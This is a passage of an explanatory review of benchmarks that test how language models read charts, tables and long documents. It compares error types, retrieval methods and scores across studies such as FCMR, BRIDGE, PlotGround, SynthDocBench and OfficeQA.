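The models failed most often at retrieval, followed by reasoning. In one reasoning error, Gemini correctly read a company's cost of goods sold as 57,846.2 in 2022 and 46,499.8 in 2023, then concluded that both were above 52,173. Claude and GPT-4o never chose the wrong modality, but they sometimes planned for only two of the three sources. Gemini never failed at planning, but it sometimes looked in the table for a value that was in the chart.

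This method probably overstates the importance of retrieval. The trace seems to end at a model's first mistake, and retrieval comes before reasoning, so when a model misreads a value, any later reasoning errors go uncounted. "Retrieval" is also narrow here, because each item has only one table and one chart. In the larger contexts that Sung and colleagues built from images and text, 55% of 75 GPT-4o errors came from using the wrong evidence, such as the wrong picture or paragraph.

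Failed retrieval may also explain why the models often answered "false". Claude accepted only 48% of the true Hard statements but rejected about 83% of the false ones. Kim and colleagues describe this as caution under uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that the prompt tells models to answer "false" when they can't find the evidence. Half of the statements are false, so that answer will often be right.

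#### Which sources caused the errors?

Kim and colleagues also counted Claude's errors by source in a sample of 90 statements at each level. They left out errors unrelated to a source, such as misunderstanding a condition.

| Level | Text | Table | Chart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 5 | 18 | 24 |
| Medium | 5 | 6 | 20 | 31 |
| Hard | 6 | 13 | 22 | 41 |

Charts caused the most errors at every level, but most of the increase from Easy to Hard came from text and tables. The researchers suggest that longer chains make mistakes with those sources more likely. The samples are too small to estimate these shares precisely. On Hard, charts caused 22 of 41 errors (54%), but the true share could plausibly be from 38% to 69%.

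The Easy row also doesn't fit its description. Twenty-four errors in 90 single-source statements would be an error rate of 27%, while Claude's score on whole Easy items implies a rate of about 9%. The researchers may have sampled 90 items, each with three statements.

They then sorted 100 of Claude's error cases by type.

| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread trend | 35 | Missing that a company's current assets rose every year |
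| Wrong ranking | 16 | Failing to identify the highest value in a stacked chart |
| Misinterpreted data | 17 | Treating −5,487 as smaller than −5,543.5 |
| Misapplied condition | 11 | Finding one company below a threshold when there were two |
| Ignored instruction or source | 9 | Rejecting a statement as ambiguous after finding the one company that fitted |
| Faulty extraction or inference | 8 | Relying on the text when the statement also required the chart |
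| Confused companies | 4 | Finding the right company, then naming another |

Trends and rankings account for 51 of the 100 cases, and FCMR takes both only from charts. A trend is harder to check than a ranking because one misread point can make the answer wrong. A model must make four comparisons to confirm that a company's sales rose every year from 2019 to 2023, but only two to find which of three companies had the highest sales in 2019.

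#### Did better prompts help?

Kim and colleagues made three changes in turn and tested Claude on 100 Hard items after each one. The unchanged prompt gave 32% accuracy.

- Converting all the evidence to text raised it to 39%.
- Listing the four stages in the prompt raised it to 42%.
- Having the model review and correct its answer raised it to 46%.

Half of the gain came from the first change, which included describing the chart in words before judging any statement. This fits the finding that charts caused the most errors. But with 100 items, gains of three or four points could easily be due to chance, so only the overall improvement is reasonably convincing.

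The main weakness of FCMR's diagnosis is that it can't separate the type of source from the reasoning skill. Charts come as images and require identifying trends or rankings, while tables come as text and require checking thresholds or computing sums. The chart errors could therefore come from misreading the images, from difficulty with trends or rankings, or from both.

### Why were tables harder in BRIDGE?

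Models had more trouble with tables than with figures on *BRIDGE*, a newer benchmark. Xiang, Han and Ding (2026) collected 262 computer science papers and had language models write 11,857 questions about their text, tables and figures. Each question comes with a record of the steps and evidence behind its answer. The researchers filtered the questions with fixed rules and a model judge, and they describe no human check.

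They tested four models, which they call ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, with three prompts each. Another model, Qwen-Plus, rated each reply from 0 to 5 for correctness and use of evidence. The table shows their average main score, grouped by where most of the evidence was.

| Model | Text | Table | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.63 | 4.10 | 4.54 |
| Gemma-3 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 4.36 |
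| Gemini-3 | 4.25 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Qwen3 | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.68 |

The three stronger models did almost as well with figures as with text but much worse with tables. Qwen3 scored about the same on text and tables. These averages are a poor basis for ranking the models because they cover different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5's averages come from 29,313 replies and Gemma-3's from 5,029, partly because Gemma-3 produced fewer valid ones.

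Better chart reading by newer models is unlikely to fully explain this pattern. The best of them do read charts better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but Gemma-3 shows the same pattern, and a Gemma 3 model scored only 19% on 100 of FCMR's Hard items, compared with Claude's 32%.

The figures also differ. FCMR uses only data charts, whereas computer science papers also contain diagrams of systems and examples of their output. A question about a diagram may not require reading any values, and the caption or text may explain what the diagram shows. Xiang and colleagues don't separate charts from other figures.

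Tables in research papers can also be dense, with many methods and measures side by side, while FCMR's tables have 15 rows and are given to models as clearly named values. Xiang and colleagues don't specify whether their models received tables as text or as images, which could make a large difference.

The mix of questions may matter even more. ChatGPT-5 scored lowest on comparative questions, which mostly involve numbers, averaging 3.69 compared with 4.77 on questions about causes. If most of the comparisons use tables, the low table scores may reflect the difficulty of comparing numbers. FCMR has the opposite bias because its trends and rankings come from charts.

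Finally, the scoring differs. A judge can give four points out of five to a roughly correct explanation of a figure, but a wrong number from a table is marked wrong. FCMR gives no credit for a partly correct item.

The two results are compatible, and the choice of questions and figures probably explains much of the difference. Neither result is good evidence that one modality is harder for models in general.

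Like *CrossModalQA*, BRIDGE provides little evidence that more hops make a question harder. ChatGPT-5 averaged 4.43 on two-hop questions and 4.42 on those with three or more.

### Can models estimate values that a chart doesn't print?

Tests of a single skill avoid some of this confusion. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, models read one value from a chart with no printed numbers, and answers are marked with a 2% tolerance. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models replied directly. The first four rows cover script-drawn charts, the fifth covers real charts, and the overall score includes both kinds.

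| Chart | People | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 93.7 | 86.4 | 71.2 | 25.2 |
| Bar | 90.1 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 22.4 |
| Radar | 84.0 | 26.9 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Area | 56.7 | 28.1 | 32.9 | 15.2 |
| Real combined bar and line | 52.0 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| All charts in the benchmark | 78.6 | 66.3 | 55.3 | 21.7 |

The small Qwen model scored three times as high as GPT-4o, so general ability was a poor guide to this skill. Radar charts, which plot values along spokes from a centre, were easy for people and very hard for models. Asking the models to reason step by step, which can't correct a misread value, made little difference to GPT-4o and Gemini and lowered Qwen's score to 60.7%.

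Newer models are much better. *PlotGround*, by a different group (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses real figures from 1,066 biology preprints whose authors had published the underlying data. Software found the data behind each figure and recalculated the plotted values, and people checked all 1,119 questions. A typical question asks for the height of a particular bar. The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 87.5% of the questions to within 5% of the true value and 73.8% to within 2%. Every model scored 11 to 24 percentage points lower under the 2% limit.

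Models often misjudged positions on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios and a small misjudgement can cause a large numerical error. An answer of 300 looked close to the true value of 252.59 on the chart but was 19% too high. Models also tended to report the nearest labelled mark. In one chart, a bar with a value of 4.99 clearly extended past the last label, 4, but eight of the 16 models answered 4.

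These scores probably overstate how well models would read a typical value, because the software chose the clearest target in each panel. It also discarded a question if its own reading differed from the recalculated value by at least 15%. This filter protects against mismatched data but may also remove charts that are hard to read.

PlotGround also provides the fair comparison that FCMR and BRIDGE lack, because it gives the same values in a figure and in a table stored as a data file. The tables were easier for a coding agent (a model that can write and run programs), which answered 90.0% of questions correctly from figures and 97.4% from tables. Using the tables also cut the cost by 72%.

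Charts that specialists use at work are much harder for models than single bars. For *Chartography*, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) had professionals write 100 tasks about charts such as wind-speed maps, survival curves and three-dimensional surfaces. GPT-5.6 Sol again scored highest, but only 45.0% even at its highest reasoning setting. Most failures were visual, such as losing track of a thin line or misreading an axis with few labels.

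A task may combine several readings with specialist knowledge, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers also kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it, so the 45% isn't a fair estimate of how models do on professional charts in general. On more ordinary material, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra answered 86.7% of 128 chart and table questions correctly in English.

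### Can models read tables in photographs and screenshots?

Tables lose much of their advantage when models receive them as images. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables from forums and other websites. They include train timetables, budgets and medical reports, and some are blurred or tilted. Five university students wrote or revised nearly all of the 928 questions. GPT-5.2 judged the replies and agreed with people about 96% of the time.

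Of 21 models, only Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered more than half of the questions correctly. All the models are from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

| Type of question | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or copying cells, or writing a formula for them | 62.8 | 53.1 |
| Adding, ranking or filtering values | 71.9 | 45.8 |
| Judging whether a claim is true | 71.6 | 56.7 |
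| Recalculating after an imagined change | 75.3 | 55.1 |
| Using the colours of cells | 55.8 | 29.2 |
| All questions | 67.9 | 46.6 |

The scores for judging claims overstate the models' ability, because random guessing would get half of these questions right, and GPT-5.2 scored barely above that. Models did worst on questions about colour, though they could often name a colour. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got 66.7% of colour-naming questions right but only 27.5% of those that involved counting coloured cells.

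Accuracy also fell as questions required more cells. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.7% when the answer depended on one cell and 57.3% when it depended on more than 30. In a separate test with 2,489 single-cell look-ups in 50 spreadsheet images, models generally did best near the top left and worse further down and to the right. A model can therefore get a sum wrong because it misread one cell far from the top left, even if its arithmetic is correct.

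Huang and colleagues sorted errors into four types: locating the wrong cells, misreading cell contents, reasoning badly and misunderstanding the question. Together, the first two accounted for most errors in nearly every model they examined. This resembles FCMR's finding about retrieval, except that the difficulty here was with tables rather than charts.

*MERIT* (2026), however, attributes most of the errors that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, made on table images to reasoning or misunderstanding the question. Misreading, looking in the wrong place or mistaking colours accounted for 167 of 405 errors, about two fifths. *MERIT* and WildTableBench used different questions and classified errors differently. *MERIT*'s images may also have been cleaner, because all its tables were available as data, while many in WildTableBench exist only as pictures.

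## How well do models find the right source in a whole page or long document?

Many of the tests above give the model the right chart or table. When the model gets a whole page, it has to find the source first, which probably explains part of GPT-4o's 16-point drop in WikiMixQA's whole-page setting. CT2C-QA tests this search on single web pages. Newer benchmarks use reports of about 50 pages, or collections of tens of thousands of pages.

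### AED, the system published with CT2C-QA

Zhao and colleagues built AED (short for allocating, expert and decision) to answer questions about pages with several tables and charts. It divides the work among agents, each a language model with its own instructions.

1. The allocating agent, which runs on GPT-4, receives the question and the page. It gives the text, each table and each chart a probability of containing the answer.
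2. AED calls an expert for every source with a probability above 0.1. The text expert reads all the text, and the table expert reads only the tables that passed. Both run on the weaker GPT-3.5.
3. The chart expert has to choose a chart before it can answer. Software reads the characters in every chart and keeps the strings that contain Chinese, such as titles and labels. A second program turns these strings and the question into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the meanings are similar. The expert ranks the charts by similarity and answers from the top one, using a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.
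4. Each expert passes on an answer and a level of confidence. The decision agent, also GPT-4, picks one answer and names the modality it came from.

For the mining question, the allocating agent might give the text 0.6, the first table 0.3 and every other table and chart 0.02. AED would then call the text expert and give the table expert only the first table. The low threshold makes AED less likely to skip the right source, but it also gives the decision agent more wrong answers to choose from.

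The allocating agent receives tags such as "img1" instead of the charts, so it must judge from the surrounding text whether a chart is relevant. The ranking step helps only after the allocating agent has called the chart expert. Because that expert uses only one chart, AED also cannot compare two charts.

### How errors multiply

Suppose that for questions about charts, the allocating agent calls the chart expert 90% of the time. The expert then picks the right chart 80% of the time and reads it correctly 60% of the time, and the decision agent keeps a correct answer 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of questions that AED gets right is:

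0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.85 ≈ 0.37

These numbers are invented, but they show why improving one step has a limited effect. Even if the chart expert read every chart perfectly, AED would reach only 61%. Redundant evidence reduces the problem, because the text expert may supply the right answer when the chart expert fails.

The table shows the actual Keyword Match scores.

| | Text | Tables | Charts | All |
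|---|---|---|---|---|
| AED | 49.2 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 33.9 |
| MultiModalQA model | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| People (300 questions) | 97 | 93 | 95 | 94.9 |

The MultiModalQA model is a very weak baseline. It was designed for English Wikipedia pages with pictures, so its score of 2.0 mainly shows that it didn't suit the task. The human score is a better guide to how much AED could still improve, although it measures agreement between people rather than agreement with the reference answers.

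Zhao and colleagues attribute the low overall score to errors that accumulate from one agent to the next. They also point out that the page's text is in one file, while each table and chart has its own, so AED must choose among more files when the answer is in a table or chart. But AED also failed on half of the text questions, where it didn't have to choose among files. Many of those failures could have occurred because GPT-3.5 misread the text or because the scoring rule rejects a correct amount given in another unit.

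### What happens when AED gets the right chart?

In a separate test, the researchers took two random questions from each page with a chart and gave the models the correct chart. The chart expert scored 49.1, GPT-4 with vision 41.0 and the open model LLaVA 20.5. MatCha, an older chart model, scored under 3 after training on PlotQA.

The chart expert's score was more than twice the 22.1 that AED scored on chart questions from whole pages. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, AED missed more than half of the questions that the expert could have answered correctly because it chose the wrong source or the wrong final answer.

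The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative. AED uses the same GPT-4 model to read images, so its 8-point lead probably comes from its instructions and how it handles the model's output. GPT-4 with vision also generated the chart questions, which may have given both systems an advantage over LLaVA.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on single charts, and they based their conclusion that it falls short on the dataset on that test. They didn't give it a whole page and ask for an answer in one step, so their results don't show whether dividing the work among agents helps.

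### A controlled test with long reports

Long real reports may also have denser layouts and more complicated charts, so it is hard to tell whether length, layout or charts made a model fail. *SynthDocBench* tries to separate these causes with 200 artificial reports, which average 51 pages, 17 charts and about 20,600 words.

The generator is designed to vary document length, layout, the mix of text and charts, and question type independently. It has six layouts, including a magazine, a dashboard and an academic paper. The topic influences the layout 60% of the time, and the generator picks the layout at random the other 40%, so a model can't reliably infer one from the other.

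The generator draws each chart from a stored record of its data and takes the reference answers from the same records. The model under test receives only images of the pages. It answers 1,788 questions of three kinds:

- chart questions, which need one chart or table
- cross-modal questions, which need a chart and text from separate sections
- complex questions, which combine two to four pieces of evidence

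GPT-5 marks each reply from 0 to 10, and a mark of 6 or more counts as correct. The main results cover eight models, though the paper mentions six or seven in other places. The table gives the percentage of each model's replies that were marked correct.

| Model | Chart | Cross-modal | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.9 | 62.8 | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 71.3 | 56.1 | 69.0 | 65.5 |
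| Qwen3-VL-235B | 64.2 | 50.3 | 61.1 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 38.7 | 45.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 38.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.6 | 29.6 | 39.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.3 | 25.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.1 |

Every model except the smallest did worst on cross-modal questions. In one example, a report's text gives 180 minutes as the longest time any developer in a study's control group spent on a task. The question asks which developer this was and how long they took in the treatment group. A chart on page 8 shows that it was developer 6, who took 85 minutes in the treatment group. None of the six models whose replies the paper prints gave either fact, and most said the answer was not in the document.

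#### Length and position

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy drops sharply as documents get longer, but none of the published tables compares accuracy by length. The tables do show that every model scored lower at the hardest of the five difficulty levels than at the level before. The reports run from 24 to 91 pages but only from about 17,400 to 25,100 words, so the longer ones mostly spread a similar amount of text over more pages.

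The evidence on position is better. The researchers grouped the chart questions by whether the chart came early, in the middle or late among the document's charts. Five of the eight models did worst on the middle group. Qwen3.5-VL fell from 82.0% on early charts to 63.5% on middle ones, while Gemini fell from 78.8% to 71.7% and recovered to 78.4% on late ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined steadily, from 41.8% on early charts to 30.1% on late ones.

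Each group has only about 180 to 240 questions, so Gemini's dip could be chance. The groups also contain different charts, and harder charts in the middle would lower several models' scores at once. Since the documents are artificial, the designers could test position directly by moving the same chart to different places and repeating the question.

The number of pages packed into each image made a much larger difference to Gemini's score. On the same documents and questions, Gemini scored 36.9% with one page per image, 72.5% with five and 79.2% with ten. The researchers conclude that models need to see several pages together, but a limit on how many images Gemini could process might also explain the result. GPT-4o scored between 35% and 40% regardless of the number of pages per image.

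The prompt's instructions also affected accuracy. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences and told the model to reply "Not found in the document" if the answer was missing. When the researchers removed these instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 31.4% to 42.2%. A low score in the table may therefore mean that a model gave up or left out details, even though it could use the document.

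#### Are charts harder to read in a long document?

*SynthDocBench* reports lower accuracy on chart questions in long documents than on ChartQA, which uses single charts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 89.0% on ChartQA to 35.3%, and Gemini's fell from 88.5% to 75.9%. Document length may not explain the whole fall, because the new charts are of 24 types, some of them unusual, and many questions ask for exact values. The paper doesn't report a test that gives models only the page with the relevant chart, which would show how much of the fall comes from document length.

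GPT-4o's errors suggest that it had more trouble reading charts than finding them. It got 72.4% of questions about trends right but only 27.1% of those about exact values. If it had usually failed to find the chart, it should have done badly on both. Gemini did about equally well on trends and values. Its advantage may come partly from having seen similar charts in training, since the researchers drew theirs with common web software.

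The researchers also tested GPT-4o on text extracted from each report, up to 60,000 characters, instead of page images. Its score on complex questions rose from 36.0% to 79.8%, while its score on chart questions fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. The comparison isn't exact because they left out 263 questions after processing failures. Even so, difficulty reading text from page images caused much of the apparent failure to reason across a long document.

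### Searching by text, by image or both

When a collection of documents is too large to fit into a model's input, a retrieval system searches the collection first and gives the model only the best matches. It can search the extracted text, images of the pages, or both.

*UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on 70,000 pages of real PDF files from eight fields, including finance, law and healthcare. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,600 questions from linked passages, tables and figures, and people checked and corrected them all. The questions are split evenly among those that need only text, only an image, both, or a table. The researchers measured completeness, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the reply.

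*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) uses 26,000 pages and 3,099 questions in fields such as energy and pharmaceuticals. Many of the question writers saw only summaries of the documents, so their questions are more like those of someone who hasn't read the page and less likely to repeat its wording.

The researchers also gave the questions to six language models without any documents. For 48.6% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The remaining "hard" questions are a better test of retrieval, because a model is unlikely to know the answers already.

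The table compares the methods. The second column gives the share of relevant pages that appeared among the first ten results. GPT-4.1 produced the answers in the third column and Gemini 3 Pro those in the fourth.

| Search method | Relevant pages found, Peng and colleagues | Completeness, Peng and colleagues | Hard questions right, Loison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.0 | 61.9 | 52.1 |
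| Page images | 82.1 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Both, searched separately | 86.4 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| None (correct pages supplied as images) | Not applicable | Not tested | 64.7 |

In Peng and colleagues' test, searching by image found slightly more of the right pages than searching by text but led to much less complete answers. They attribute this to GPT-4.1 using extracted text and separate figures better than whole-page images, and to the image search returning more irrelevant material. Their "text-only" system limits only the search to text. It still gives the model any figures and tables attached to the passages it finds, so its more complete answers don't show that a model can do without pictures.

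Loison and colleagues compared page images with extracted text more directly. With the same search results, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54.5% of the hard questions from page images and 51.7% from extracted text. Gemini 3 Pro is newer than GPT-4.1 and may read page images better. The extracted text in this test also lacked figures.

Combining the two searches gave the best result in both studies, but it beat the better single method by 3.5 points in one and only 0.2 in the other. Peng and colleagues also tried systems that embed text and images with the same model and search them together. These systems' answers scored 63.7 and 63.9 for completeness, slightly lower than answers from two separate searches.

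Reordering search results can matter more than the choice between searching text and searching images. Loison and colleagues added a reranker, a model that compares each result with the question again and reorders the list. They measured the order with a score that is 100 when the most relevant pages come first. Reranking raised a text search from 50.4 to 63.6, putting it ahead of an image search using the same base model, which rose only from 57.6 to 57.8.

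### Is finding the evidence the main problem?

On the hard questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 points lower with the best search results than with the correct pages. But it still got 35% of them wrong with the correct pages, so most of its errors didn't depend on the search.

Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its completeness was 70.8 when it received the whole document as images, 76.3 when it received only the correct pages as images, and 84.0 when it received the exact passages, tables and figures as separate items. Changing the form of the evidence helped at least as much as removing the irrelevant pages.

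How much searching lowers performance also depends on the kind of evidence. The table shows Claude's completeness when it used the combined search and when it received the exact evidence.

| Evidence needed | Combined search | Exact evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.3 | 92.3 | 6.0 |
| Table | 85.3 | 87.0 | 1.7 |
| Text and image | 71.9 | 81.3 | 9.4 |
| Image | 64.4 | 75.6 | 11.2 |

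Tables caused little trouble, unlike in BRIDGE, where models did worse with tables than with figures. Peng and colleagues' software extracts tables as text before the search, which makes them easier to find. When a question needed an image, the evidence was harder to find, and the question was harder to answer even once the model had that evidence.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model can identify where the answer came from. Loison and colleagues asked two models to draw boxes around the evidence for their answers, then measured the overlap with boxes drawn by people. The overlap between two people averaged 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.07 and a Qwen3-VL model scored 0.09. Most of the problem was that the models overlooked evidence. Gemini marked fewer than two fifths of the pages where people had drawn a box.

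### Where performance stands in late 2026

The newest models do well when the evidence is in one document. On VELD-QA, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 79% of questions correctly from whole documents. Scores are lower when the system must search a large archive or combine several sources.

OfficeQA is the clearest example of an archive test. Databricks, a data and AI company, built it from the US Treasury Bulletin, a financial publication that began in 1939. The Bulletin's archive resembles a company's private files but is freely available. It has about 89,000 pages, some of them poor scans of dense tables.

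EvalScope's *OfficeQA* describes a version of the benchmark in which the model works as an agent, using ordinary search commands to find and open the relevant parts of about 900 text files. The full set has 246 questions, and a harder set called OfficeQA Pro has 133. The questions mainly involve text and tables, so OfficeQA provides little evidence about chart reading.

Models can answer few of the questions from memory. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored under 5% without the documents. People take an average of 50 minutes per question, according to a summary on daily.dev, which also reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 45% on the full set and under 25% on the hardest questions.

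Newer models do much better. Parsewise, a company that makes document-analysis software, published results in July 2026 for the hardest version of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 52.6%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 57.9%. Parsewise's own system got 78 questions right, one more than Fable 5.

Databricks has since released a second version, OfficeQA Pro V2. In its tests, the best combination of model and search software reached 60%. Databricks ran the same models with their standard software and with its own agent, Genie, which converts the documents into a cleaner form before searching them. Genie raised accuracy by an average of 24 points, so a model's score on this test depends heavily on the software around it. Parsewise now lists its own agent, Navi, as the leader on V2.

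Tests that require several sources also remain difficult. In *ChartWalker*, whose questions span several charts, systems must find those charts in a large collection. The best model answered 64% of the 564 questions correctly, and most results on the complex questions were below 30%.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,024 questions for *TopoGraphRAG-Bench* about 201 documents that average 45 pages. They removed questions linking two facts if a model could answer them from either source alone, and cross-modal questions if it could answer them without figures or tables. Questions that summarise several facts had to require at least three of them.

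Of six retrieval systems tested, the three that search only text scored between 31% and 40%, and one that searches page images scored 35%. The best two, which connect facts from text, tables and figures in a network, scored 53% and 54%. On questions with more than one piece of evidence, answers from the top system, MegaRAG, covered 73% of the required reasoning steps. MegaRAG often found much of the evidence but still failed to combine it into a correct answer.
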